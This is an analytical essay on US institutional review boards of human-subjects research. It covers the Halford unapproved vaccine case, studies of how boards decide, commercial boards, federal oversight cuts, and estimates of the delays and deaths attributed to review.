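William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University (SIU), tested a herpes vaccine on people without any board's approval. He had developed the vaccine from a weakened live herpes virus. KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.* reports that in 2013 he injected at least eight patients with it at a Holiday Inn Express and a Crowne Plaza near his laboratory. He was not a physician and did not get written consent. In an email to one participant, he wrote that it would be "suicide" to be too public about his methods.

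Halford had learned in 2011 that he had a rare cancer, and he did not expect to live long enough to test the vaccine through the usual process. In 2016 his company ran a trial on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts, again without a review board. He died in June 2017. SIU's board learned of the possible earlier experiments only that summer, too late to discipline him, and found "serious noncompliance", according to KFF Health News' *University Was Tipped Off To Possible Unauthorized Trials Of Herpes Vaccine*.

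The legal consequences for everyone else were slight. The FDA opened a criminal investigation (CNN 2018), but it led to no charges, according to the Illinois Times. OHRP said that at least 15 people besides Halford had been injected between 2011 and 2014, but it told SIU in September 2022 that it would impose no sanctions because it was "far from clear" that it could prove the university responsible. Halford had used his university email account and kept doses of the vaccine in a university freezer, but SIU maintained that he had hidden his work from it and had acted outside his job.

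Three patients sued the company, saying the vaccine had left them with complications such as worse outbreaks and nerve pain. Other patients are grateful to Halford and say their symptoms improved. Both accounts could be true, and an approved trial with a control group would have been a much better way to find out.

SIU had promised to follow federal standards in all its clinical trials, whoever paid for them. That promise formally gave the board authority over Halford's work, but the board had no way of knowing that the work existed. SIU's lawyer told OHRP that when a researcher deliberately hides an experiment, it is "difficult, if not impossible" to prevent it. The claim is self-serving but probably true, at least for a board that waits for researchers to submit protocols.

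### The harm that did not happen

No board in these cases refused a study and held out against an institution or sponsor that wanted it. We cannot infer from them how rare such refusals are, because a refusal is less likely to become public than a death, which attracts federal investigators, reporters and lawyers. Refusals are recorded in the board's minutes, which the Common Rule does not require anyone to publish, and neither the researcher nor the university has much reason to publicize them.

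Even a well-documented refusal does not prove that the board prevented harm, because nobody knows how the study would have turned out. If the Bayview board had refused the hexamethonium study, Roche would probably have lived, and the researchers might have complained for years that the board had blocked good science because of the label on a bottle.

Hopkins is weak evidence that full-board review adds little. Its full boards had skipped proper discussion of most studies, and the scandal concerned one death. But a subcommittee had still looked at the studies, and the researchers still expected someone to check them. OHRP was also examining the boards' procedures and did not count injuries across 2,400 studies. A better measure would be how many protocols the boards at Duke and Hopkins changed or rejected when they went back and reviewed them properly.

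Another useful comparison would be between boards that disagreed about the same study. The Inspector General found that sponsors sometimes shop around for a favourable board, and in 1998 recommended requiring them to disclose earlier reviews. Neither NIH nor the FDA had required this by 2000. Such disclosures would let researchers follow studies that one board refused and another approved, and see what happened to the subjects. This would come closer to measuring the harm that boards prevent than collecting scandals does.

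Defenders of boards have a good reason not to judge them by how often they refuse studies. Researchers know that a board will read their protocol, so they drop the studies they expect it to refuse and redesign the doubtful ones. On this view, a board that refuses almost nothing may be working very well. Halford's secrecy gives the argument some support, because he evidently thought he could not do his experiments openly. Hiding them must have made it harder to recruit people, but he still went ahead.

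Critics reply that other things changed in the same decades. Beecher's article and the Tuskegee scandal had made researchers ashamed of practices their teachers had accepted, and lawsuits gave universities a financial reason to be careful. Gelsinger's family sued Penn in September 2000 and settled by November. Even without a board, a researcher today might avoid a Tuskegee-style study out of conscience or fear of a jury.

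Both sides are probably partly right, but the effects of boards, professional norms and legal action overlap too much to separate in these cases. The journal that published the Facebook paper expects authors to follow the Common Rule, so a professional norm now relies on the same standards that boards apply. *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death* reports that the government's settlement with Penn required more board oversight, so legal action can strengthen boards too. Boards may also have helped create the norms that critics credit instead, by making thousands of researchers explain the risks of their studies to a committee.

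Deterrence also works only if the researcher can foresee the objection. It is most plausible for a study as crude as Tuskegee, which any investigator would now expect a board to refuse. It could have done little to protect Roche, because the researchers had missed the evidence that hexamethonium could damage her lungs. When researchers overlook a danger like that, somebody on the board has to find it.

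## How boards decide, from records, observation and test submissions

Boards very rarely refuse a study outright. They usually approve it, often after asking for changes, most commonly to the consent form. This pattern doesn't show whether they would notice a danger like the one the Bayview board missed. To find out more, researchers have counted boards' decisions, sat in on their meetings and sent the same protocol to many boards.

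### Approvals, revisions and refusals

In 1984, Rowan Chlebowski published a count of the decisions one board at a large teaching hospital made over 12 months. The board approved 27.9 percent of 168 new protocols without comment and 64.4 percent with comments, and it postponed decisions on the other 13. It refused none, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*.

Researchers resubmitted nine of the 13 deferred protocols and dropped the other four. The board approved all nine, so its official refusal rate was zero, but researchers dropped 2.4 percent of the 168 protocols after the board withheld approval. One year at one hospital is also too small a sample to show that refusals never happen. A board that refused 1.8 percent of protocols on average would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none out of 168.

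Political scientists had even less trouble with boards. Robert Cleary surveyed the heads of political science departments for a 1987 paper, and they reported that boards had approved 159 protocols without changes and 22 after changes, and had denied none. Fewer than half of the heads he wrote to replied, and political science research, such as interviewing city councillors, is seldom dangerous, so his figures are weak evidence of how boards treat drug trials.

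Boards seem to have become more demanding in the years when the federal government was writing their veto into law. When Bernard Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 biomedical boards in 1969, 34 percent had never changed or rejected a project. Bradford Gray and colleagues later studied boards at 61 institutions for the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report. Between July 1974 and June 1975, those boards approved 44 percent of studies as submitted, and changed or asked for more information about 50 percent. The two surveys counted different things, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Boards also varied widely. In Gray's survey, 14 percent modified every study they saw, while 22 percent modified no more than a third.

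A refusal rate near zero could mean that board members dislike turning down their colleagues and spend their time on wording instead. It could also mean that the veto works so well that boards rarely have to use it, since a researcher who cannot start without approval will agree to almost any change. The rate would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what boards change.

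Most of the changes in Gray's survey concerned consent forms and procedures, yet on average the revised forms were not statistically significantly more readable or complete than the originals. Pressure on reviewers to find fault might explain some of this. According to Report on Research Compliance, Eric Mah, the former member of the health department's advisory committee who spoke at its successor's webcast, said reviewers sometimes "think we have to find something" or else they feel they aren't doing their job. He thought it was often fine to approve a study as submitted.

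Chlebowski's deferrals look better. The board deferred some studies because it doubted that the design could answer the research question, which made it hard to judge whether the risk was worth taking. It deferred others because lay members worried that the subjects had too little protection, or because the consent form had major problems. Boards exist to raise these objections, which probably did more good than hundreds of edits to consent forms.

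Reviewers can also re-examine studies that boards have approved. The federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments did this in the 1990s with 125 protocols that five federal departments and agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. At least two people reviewed the documents for each protocol and rated it from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). They gave 68 percent of the protocols a 1 or 2 and 14 percent a 4 or 5. Every study rated 4 or 5 carried more than minimal risk. Some consent forms suggested that an experimental drug might help the patient when this was highly unlikely.

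If the raters were right, boards approved a worrying number of the most dangerous studies despite serious faults. But the raters were judging paperwork, and a researcher may explain a study to patients much better than her consent form does. The sample was also far from typical, since two-thirds of the protocols involved radiation. The ratings are still better evidence about the quality of review than a refusal rate is, because the raters reassessed whether boards should have approved the studies.

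### What the people involved think of review

In Gray's survey, between 96 and 99 percent of both board members and researchers agreed that review had protected subjects at least to some extent. But 43 percent of biomedical researchers and 49 percent of behavioural and social scientists thought that boards made judgments they were not qualified to make.

Two decades later, NIH paid for a survey of many more boards, 491 in all. Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998), in *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, concluded that the boards gave adequate protection at a reasonable cost and needed no major adjustment. They also estimated that these boards carried out 284,000 reviews in a year, made up of 105,000 first reviews of new studies, 116,000 yearly reviews and 63,000 reviews of changes to approved studies. That averages 578 reviews per board, or about eleven a week, and it's hard to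 see how part-time members could have looked closely at every file. The Inspector General issued her warning about overworked boards in the same month that the evaluation came out.

Bell and colleagues based their verdict on answers from more than 2,000 researchers, board chairs, members, administrators and institution officials, all of whom either ran the boards or needed something from them. Just over half of the researchers who received the questionnaire answered it. Such a survey can show that boards are tolerable to work with and pick up complaints about delay or incompetence, but it would miss a subject who was never told about a risk.

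High satisfaction among researchers may even be a sign of weaker review. Gray and colleagues found that people tended to have a lower opinion of boards that asked for more information or made frequent changes. A university that judged its board by researchers' satisfaction would therefore reward it for asking less.

Later reviews of the literature found the same gap. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of American boards. The studies documented plenty of variation in how boards were organized and what they decided, but provided little evidence on whether review protected anyone. Four years later, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers, of which 74 percent assessed administrative processes and 52 percent reported the views of board members. Only seven studied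 research participants.

AEREO, a research group on ethics review at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a reason for this imbalance. The burdens of review and the injuries that occur are easy to document, but it is difficult to show that a board prevented an injury. We should therefore be wary of concluding that boards do more harm than good merely because researchers have measured the harm more carefully.

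### What members talk about

Charles Lidz and colleagues studied whether board members discussed the Common Rule's conditions for approval. They observed 20 boards at 10 large medical institutions and documented 104 protocol reviews, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*.

The boards consistently discussed the consent document and asked for changes to it in 88 percent of cases. They were much less thorough about the other conditions. In half of the reviews, nobody compared the study's risks with its benefits, although the rule requires that comparison. In 21 percent of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, the board did not discuss how to reduce the risk. When a protocol excluded some group of people without explaining why, the board did not discuss the exclusion 60 percent of the time. Members also rarely talked about data monitoring or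 the protection of vulnerable people.

Members may have considered a question even if nobody raises it at the meeting. They read the file beforehand, and they may have nothing to say about a study's risks if those are obviously acceptable. A reviewer may also have settled a point with the researcher earlier. But a full-board meeting is supposed to let one member notice what another missed, and this cannot happen if everyone weighs the risks in private. OHRP made much the same complaint about Johns Hopkins after Ellen Roche's death.

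Consent forms attract attention partly because any board member can object to a confusing sentence, while few know enough pharmacology to ask whether a drug could damage the lungs.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* takes these results as evidence of a deeply flawed system. It also faults the boards for often asking researchers to change their study designs, on the grounds that design is usually considered outside a board's job. The rule better supports the boards on this point. It requires them to find that the design minimizes risks, and a study too badly designed to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing.

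The sociologist Laura Stark studied how board members reach agreement. *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), based partly on her observation of three boards, describes members who judged an investigator they had never met by how carefully she had prepared her paperwork. They took spelling mistakes and inconsistencies as a sign of how she would treat her subjects. Boards also relied on their own past decisions, which Stark calls "local precedents". A board that had once let a researcher pay subjects in a certain way would tend to allow it again.

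This is a sensible way for busy people to decide, and it makes each board more consistent with itself. It also makes two competent boards more likely to diverge over time, because each follows its own past decisions and usually doesn't see the other's. Judging researchers' character by their paperwork seems more doubtful. A careless form may well come from a careless researcher, but a university with a good grants office can produce a tidy form for anyone.

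Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist, interviewed 46 board chairs, members and administrators for *The Ethics Police?* (2015). They often attributed differences between boards to local community values, the traditional justification for having local boards. Klitzman found that much of the variation had more to do with the personalities on the board and the institution's history, such as an earlier run-in with federal auditors. If he is right, patients in Ohio and Oregon may get different protection for reasons unrelated to what people in either state want.

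### One protocol, many boards

In 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz asked boards at 32 major universities with medical colleges to review the same three protocols, and 22 agreed to do so. They had deliberately given each protocol serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form.

The boards disagreed with one another, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. They objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, but different boards found different problems. The boards had volunteered to take part and to document their judgments, so they had good reason to be especially careful, and their ordinary work was probably no better.

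The chair of one of the boards later objected that scientific design was not a board's responsibility, and that boards did not need more regulation to make them consistent. He had a point about consistency, since boards that all approved the same bad protocol would protect nobody. The flaws the boards missed are therefore a more serious result than their disagreement.

Lee Green and colleagues had no plan to test boards at all. They wanted to run an observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs primary care clinics, and had designed it to qualify for expedited review. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), they describe what happened when they applied for permission at each site:

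| Decision on the same study | Sites |
|---|---|
| Exempted it from review | 1 |
| Gave it expedited review | 10 |
| Required full-board review | 31 |
| Refused it as too risky | 1 |

Green and colleagues say the exemption was a mistake because the study did not qualify for one. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12 percent asked for changes to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the rest wanted new wording in the consent form. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

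The study was much less dangerous than a drug trial. Green and colleagues' account may also be somewhat harsh, because they were applicants with good reason to be annoyed. But the boards were deciding on a real study, which removes the main weakness of Goldman and Katz's test. All of the sites also belonged to the same federal health system. The one board of 43 that refused had the power to keep its clinic out of a study that nearly all the others considered acceptable.

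In *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, other Veterans Affairs researchers blame this kind of variation on unclear guidelines and boards' fear of legal liability. They recommend that researchers help boards judge risk properly, and they think accreditation, in which an outside body checks a board against a common standard, might make boards more uniform.

Variation between boards can weaken the veto. The federal rule lets a researcher take a refused study to another board, so a sponsor may need only one lenient board. Suppose, for illustration, that each board independently has a one in three chance of approving a certain bad study. One board would stop the study two times out of three. A sponsor willing to try three boards would get an approval about 70 percent of the time, because the chance of three refusals is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent.

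In 2009 GAO tested IRBs with an undercover investigation. It invented a medical device, wrote a protocol for testing it on people, and contacted three independent IRBs. One approved the protocol. That board then agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new subjects into existing ones, and it later closed.

The test shows that a board registered with the government and open for business could approve an experiment on people with a device that did not exist. The other two boards did not approve it, even though they stood to earn fees from the study. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often commercial boards approve studies they shouldn't, and the test can't show that commercial boards are worse than university boards because it didn't include any university boards.

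GAO also made up a review board and registered it with OHRP, which accepted the registration. HHS officials replied that they did not check whether registration information was true, lacked the staff to do so, and did not think it worthwhile. In response, OHRP added disclaimers to its website warning that registration did not mean it had judged a board competent. The disclaimers are accurate, but a patient who reads that a "registered" board approved her trial is unlikely to look them up.

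### Boards that sponsors pay

A commercial board approved the fake device, and commercial boards have become much more important since then. By 2021 they were reviewing almost half of research on investigational drugs. Mergers, partly financed by private equity, have left fewer companies doing this work. Federally funded studies at several sites are required to use a single board, which may bring commercial boards more work because people think they have more experience in that role.

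A company that pays for a review wants it to be quick and favourable, and can take its next study elsewhere if it isn't. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve protocols, and to do so quickly, to satisfy clients. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Sherrod Brown and Bernie Sanders, who had asked for GAO's investigation, emphasized this danger when it came out. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023) adds that at least one board said it had no policy to reduce such conflicts of interest, and that at least four of six independent boards did not routinely visit research sites.

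The senators read a bit too much into this evidence. The federal rules allow boards to send someone to watch a study but don't require routine visits, so a board that makes none may be complying fully with the law. Most of the experts GAO interviewed described possible harm from private investment, but GAO used "most" to mean at least half of a group, which here could be as few as six people out of eleven. The experts were also describing what might go wrong, which isn't evidence that commercial boards have approved more bad studies than university boards have.

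Commercial boards usually reply that the sponsor pays for the review whatever they decide, and that they keep the staff who win business apart from the members who vote. The 11 organisations that GAO selected, some of them commercial, generally reported following recommended practices for improving review. A company that sells only reviews also has a lot to lose from a scandal, as the board that approved the fake device discovered, whereas a university would survive a scandal over its board much more easily.

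These are decent answers to the crude charge that sponsors buy individual approvals, but they are weaker against the worry about repeat business. A board can charge the same fee for a refusal as for an approval and still know that refusing could lose it a sponsor's next twenty trials. Members who never speak to the sales staff may still know which clients the company depends on.

Jonathan Green, who directs the office that oversees NIH's own research on human subjects, thinks this debate is too easy on universities. In *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023), speaking for himself, not NIH, he points out that a university sets its own board's budget. Investigators can complain to the university's leaders about a difficult board, or move to another university and take their grants with them. Most subjects don't know the board exists, and they have no way to hold it to account.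 A university board may therefore face much the same pressure as a commercial one, even though no sponsor pays it a fee.

Green and a co-author propose that the government fund non-profit boards that belong to no research institution. They also want a process for deciding claims by subjects who say that a board's failures harmed them. Public funding would remove the main problem, which is that boards have clients. It would also make every board in the country dependent on the federal budget, and the events of 2025 at OHRP suggest that this funding could be precarious.

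### Federal oversight since 2023

Federal agencies inspect few boards each year. In 2023 GAO reported that the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, while OHRP aimed to do three or four routine ones annually. At the FDA's pace, visiting each of the country's 2,300 boards once would take about 17 years. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed.

Inspectors also check whether a board follows the regulations, which doesn't show whether its subjects are safer. GAO found that neither the FDA nor OHRP had ever assessed how well review protects people. It asked the department to bring experts together to find ways to measure this, and suggested options including audits by other boards, surveys of subjects, and mock protocols like those Goldman and Katz used.

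OHRP passed the question to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts that had advised the department since 2003. In October, SACHRP (2023) replied that the problem was hard. It said inspections tended to focus on what was easy to check, such as whether enough members attended. Training could be counted, but well-trained members might still be overworked. Accreditation would probably help, but few boards had it, and requiring it would likely force many small boards to close.

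SACHRP recommended spending more in the short term on the existing inspections, peer review and training, while admitting that all of these were only proxies for effectiveness. It also wanted the government to fund research into better measures. This was fair advice, but it left the department knowing no more about whether boards work than before. A sceptic might have preferred mock protocols, since these at least contain known flaws that a board either finds or misses.

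The FDA made more progress with inspections. In a review it finished in May 2024, it found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection. It estimated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it was doing. It therefore plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, with no timetable for the rest, according to GAO. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, because one bad decision at a large commercial board can affect subjects all over the country.

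OHRP was already doing less enforcement before the recent cuts. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* for September 2017 describes an Inspector General's finding that the number of formal investigations OHRP opened in response to allegations had dropped steeply over several years. A serious investigation can take up most of a small office's time. After a subject in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide, OHRP found failures in how the institute's board reviewed research and paused all HHS-funded clinical research there. Lisa Buchanan, who then ran OHRP's compliance division, said in a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society that the case took up 60 to 70 percent of the division's time.

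Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, put OHRP's staff at about 10 after the cuts that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength. An HHS press secretary, quoted by PureSource News, said that OHRP remained "fully engaged and capable", but OHRP itself told GAO that staff reductions had slowed its work on the 2023 recommendations. HHS also moved OHRP under a new Assistant Secretary for Enforcement, according to TechTarget's *Paula M Stannard appointed as OCR director*, but that move does not in itself add inspectors.

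HHS ended SACHRP on 31 March 2025. The White House did not explain why it had closed particular committees, but told Michigan Public for *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) that those it had dissolved were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". SACHRP had studied how to measure boards and come back with proxies, which someone might well call ineffective, but it had also told the government, for free, what further research would be needed. Its private successor, the National Committee for Human Research Protections, can still offer advice, but it has no official role in the department, which has no duty to reply. Several hundred people watched the new committee's first webcast on administrative approval.

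By December 2025 OHRP was working on a new way to choose boards for inspection, using data on complaints and on how much federally funded research each board oversees. GAO still listed its recommendation on OHRP's inspections as open. It had closed its recommendation on board effectiveness as "implemented" because the department had held meetings and gathered expert opinions, even though the department had adopted no new measure. This was defensible, since GAO had asked for measures only "as appropriate", but it means the government can mark the task as finished without having learned whether boards protect people.

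During her short time as director of OHRP, Molly Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new employee to coordinate experiments on parts of the Common Rule, including the single-board requirement. Agencies can waive elements of the rule, so they could in principle run randomized trials in which only some studies follow a requirement. NIH had also agreed to fund routine audits of the research it supports at outside institutions.

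HHS dismissed Klote effective 18 July 2025. The audit plan had already stopped when the NIH official who agreed to it retired, and the agreement with Veterans Affairs was still waiting for signatures, according to *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025). Klote favoured deregulation and suspected that some of the rule's requirements did not work, but she did not want to change them without data, which she said no one had collected.

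## Estimates of what review costs in time, money and lives

The delay that review causes is easier to measure than the protection it provides, and many universities publish how long their boards take. These figures support some of the complaints about delay. Estimates of the lives lost to delay are much less reliable, and the best-known one has little to do with how long boards take.

### How long review takes

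The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) collects review times from the programmes it accredits. In 2022 the median time from submission was 42 days to full-board approval, 18 days to expedited approval, and 10 days to a decision that a study was exempt, according to Indiana University's *IU HRPP Quarterly Report*.

Approval times at individual institutions vary a lot. The median for full-board approval at Indiana University was 14 days in one quarter of fiscal 2025 and 39 in the next. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, had monthly medians between 38 and 85 days from December 2023 to December 2024. At Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, the average time for full-board approval rose from 59 days in 2023 to 77 in 2024, according to its *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*, and to 94 in early 2025, according to its *Q1 January to March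 2025 Quarterly Report*. The median in early 2025 was lower, at 71 days, because some very slow reviews pull up the average.

Small campuses can be much quicker. *Institutional Review Board Activity FY2024* (UCCS, 2025) gives an average review time of 10 days for exempt and expedited studies at the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus, where only 2 percent of applications went to the full board.

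Counts of how long review takes usually include the time researchers spend answering the board. In New South Wales, Australia, the average application in 2012 took 77 days, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers (David Hunter, *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, 2015). Blaming the researchers for all 32 days would be unfair, because some of the questions they were answering were probably pointless.

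Sometimes the researchers account for more of a study's delay than the board does. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a hospital improvement study that 14 American sites joined. The local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit it to their boards, the boards took 14 days to approve it, and the researchers took another 30 days to start.

*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (R. Brandon Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) reports how long a small company waited to test a monitoring device at four American children's hospitals. Contract talks took an average of 41 weeks, budget talks 36 and local board reviews 14. An outside board that the hospitals agreed to rely on took 42 weeks to approve the first site, but only about four for each later one.

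Many of these steps ran at the same time, so their durations should not be added up. If the lawyers need 41 weeks and the board needs 14 of the same weeks, abolishing the board would not bring the trial forward. This is a good defence of the local boards but a weak one of the outside board, which took as long over the first site as the lawyers took over a contract.

Researchers' own paperwork also causes delay. In *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials*, sites met their deadlines for board review and contracts more often than those for training certificates and similar documents, which the research team controlled entirely.

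Slow starts seem to go with poor recruitment. Ratnayake, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies*, examined 315 studies at the University of Kansas Cancer Center. The median study took 171 business days, or about eight months, from its first committee approval to being ready for patients. That time covers several scientific committees and other steps as well as the review board. Studies that reached at least 70 percent of their recruitment goal had a median of 140.5 days, compared with 187 for the rest. But a complicated trial may be both slow to approve and hard to recruit for, so speeding up the paperwork might not bring in more patients.

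In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Joshua Pearce (2026) thinks the evidence that boards slow research is overwhelming. He was answering Min-Fu Tsan, who had defended the present system and said Pearce had no data showing delay. But two of Pearce's most striking figures are poor measures of ordinary review. One is a median of 216 days to approval in a trauma trial that enrolled patients without their prior consent. The other is 784 days in a multinational stroke trial, counted from the first submission to a regulator until a site opened.

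Pearce gives the example of the "real-time IRB", an experiment that cut one board's review time from 63 days to 18.8. This shows that a board can remove most of its delay, but the times don't show whether the faster reviews caught as many problems.

### What review costs in money

Much less is known about the cost in money. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists salaries, fees, office space, training, accreditation, and the hours researchers spend on applications as the costs to count. Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, two critics of the system, mention scattered data suggesting that compliance can take as much as 15 percent of a research budget. That is the top of a range, and many studies must cost far less to review.

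Northwestern University's board grew from two staff in the late 1990s to 45 by 2007, according to a review of Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The company testing the children's device spent about $500,000 on its trial, nearly half of it on protocol development, oversight and regulatory advice. Most of that share seems to have gone toward producing data the FDA would accept, which the company would have had to pay for even without a review board.

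### Counting deaths from delay

If a treatment works, some patients will die because it arrived late. In 2011 Whitney, a physician and lawyer who had served on Stanford's review board, and Schneider, of the University of Michigan, proposed a way to count them:

Deaths = eligible patients per month × reduction in the death rate × months of delay × rise in the share of eligible patients treated

The last term is there because doctors take up new treatments gradually and some patients never get them. Whitney and Schneider assume that a delay moves the whole process back by the same number of months.

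Their example is ISIS-2, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival, which recruited 17,200 heart-attack patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. It tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Together, the two drugs cut deaths from heart and circulatory causes over the next five weeks by 42 percent.

Britain recruited about 6,000 of the patients and the United States only 400. British doctors could get consent just by telling patients they would be in a research study. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form while having a heart attack. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, thought this explained the difference.

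Whitney and Schneider estimated that 19,633 Americans a month were eligible for the treatment. They took 31 percent of the 760,000 people who went to hospital with heart attacks in 1987 and divided by 12. The treatment lowered the death rate by about 5.6 percentage points. No more than 1 percent of eligible patients received it before the trial, and about 76 percent did by 1998, a rise of 75 points.

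The estimate of the delay assumes that the US could have recruited as many patients as Britain, 177 a month instead of 12, and that the trial would then have finished eight months sooner. Hunter calculates the resulting deaths as 19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75%, or 6,538, though these rounded inputs give slightly more. That is about 820 deaths for every month of delay.

The length of the delay is the weakest input, and the total rises and falls in proportion to it. Keeping everything else the same gives:

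| Assumed delay | Where the figure comes from | Deaths in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | Median full-board approval time in 2022 | about 1,100 |
| 6 months | Collins's own estimate | about 4,900 |
| 8 months | The US recruits as many patients as Britain | about 6,500 |
| 20 months | The US recruits at Britain's rate per head | about 16,300 |

Only the first row describes a board's review time, and it applies a modern figure to a trial from the 1980s. The other three depend on how many Americans would have joined under British rules. Whitney and Schneider admit they can't prove how much of the delay was due to consent.

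Whitney and Schneider also gave ranges for the other two uncertain inputs. With a delay of six months, a 4.5-point fall in the death rate and a 68-point rise in use, the formula gives about 3,600 deaths. With a delay of 20 months, a 6.6-point fall and a 79-point rise, it gives about 20,000. Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that the consent rules caused the whole six-month delay, so it would be lower still if American hospitals had other reasons for recruiting so few patients.

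The idea goes back to a 1992 book chapter by Collins, Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who blamed the American consent rules for "at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths" worldwide. Collins had run the trial, so he knew it well, but he had good reason to be annoyed with the people who had slowed it down.

### Consent rules and board review

All of the delay in the ISIS-2 estimate comes from slow recruitment, not from waiting for a board. Hunter argues that we shouldn't attribute this delay to regulation, because researchers ought to get informed consent whether or not a committee makes them.

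Abolishing boards would not abolish the duty to ask people before experimenting on them, but that duty doesn't require a 1,750-word consent form. According to Astral Codex Ten, Harvard's board insisted on a four-page form that warned, among other things, that the aspirin might taste bad. The blog also describes an experiment by Lasagna and Epstein in which people who read a short form scored twice as high on a comprehension test as people who read a long one. If the board had asked for a shorter form, patients could have been better informed and the trial could have finished sooner. Nobody knows how much sooner, because the British comparison involved hardly any consent.

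Researchers who run trials comparing commonly used treatments make a similar complaint. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* quotes Richard Platt and colleagues, who object that consent requirements "become barriers to even low-risk studies" meant to find better ways of protecting patients. A doctor can choose either treatment without special permission, but needs a protocol, board approval and a consent form to study which one is better.

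Hunter's other main objection is that Whitney and Schneider look at projects when they should look at researchers. Hunter argues that a researcher waiting for approval works on something else, so the total amount of research barely changes. This is a good reply if the other project is about as valuable. It is weaker for a new drug, which usually goes through three stages of trials, with a board's review before each. The researcher's other work won't help the patients waiting for that drug, though it may help someone else.

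ISIS-2 was also an exceptional trial, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledge. It found a cheap treatment that nearly halved mortality from one of the most common causes of death. Most trials find nothing like that, and delaying a trial of an ineffective treatment causes no deaths. Multiplying 6,538 by the number of trials in a year would therefore greatly overstate the deaths caused by delay. Whitney and Schneider rightly propose adding up the deaths from only those trials that succeeded, but they did not do so.

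Christie and colleagues made an earlier estimate for Australian cancer research as a whole. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and improvements in survival were saving roughly 360 more lives annually. Ethics review of one cancer trial took about two months, a sixth of a year, so they attributed a sixth of the 360, or 60 deaths a year, to delay. This assumes that research caused all of the improvement, and that the delay to one trial is typical of all the research that benefits Australian cancer patients, including research done in other countries.

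Some defenders refuse to make this calculation. First Things' *human subjects research ethics protections should not be dilluted* (2011) objected that protecting subjects has always come before speed since the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people drawn up after the trials of Nazi doctors. It also said Whitney and Schneider wanted to consider scrapping boards, though they had asked whether the system should be reformed or replaced if it did more harm than good.

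The principle is reasonable when a faster trial would expose subjects to more danger. It applies poorly to ISIS-2, because some doctors were already using the treatment and others weren't, and a shorter form would not have made anyone's treatment riskier.

### The intensive-care checklists

Critics also point to a case in which federal officials stopped a study meant to get doctors to follow basic hygiene. Most details of the case come from an Astral Codex Ten review that is second-hand and hostile to regulators. It also dates Ellen Roche's death to 1998 instead of 2001, so it is not a reliable source for exact facts.

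Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, helped develop checklists to prevent infections in intensive care, with steps such as washing hands before a procedure. He then had nurses remind doctors who skipped a step. In his own unit this reportedly saved about eight lives and $2 million a year. He worked with Michigan's hospital association, whose members included poorly funded hospitals in Detroit, to find out whether it would work elsewhere.

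The Hopkins board approved the study and decided that certain privacy requirements did not apply because the researchers would not collect personal data about patients. Early results suggested that the checklists were saving tens or even hundreds of lives a month.

In 2007 OHRP read about the study in the *New Yorker*, investigated, and decided that the Hopkins board had been wrong. It stopped the study and said the researchers could restart only with consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, plus approval from a board at each hospital. Most of the patients were unconscious, and some of the Detroit hospitals had no board.

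When reporters asked what harm the study could do, OHRP suggested that the checklists might take up time doctors needed for more important things, or that nurses' reminders might damage communication on the ward. Both were possible, but the study was a way to find out whether they happened, and it's hard to see how getting signed consent from each patient would have made the reminders safer.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, took the case to journalists and politicians, and OHRP backed down after about six months. Astral Codex Ten says the checklists saved about 1,500 lives during the study, and tens of thousands after other hospitals adopted them.

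The 1,500 is an estimate of lives the checklists saved, not of deaths caused by the interruption. The Common Rule covers research, so a Michigan hospital could have kept telling its doctors to wash their hands as part of ordinary care. The number of deaths depends on how many hospitals stopped doing this, or started later, because of OHRP, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that nobody knows how many did.

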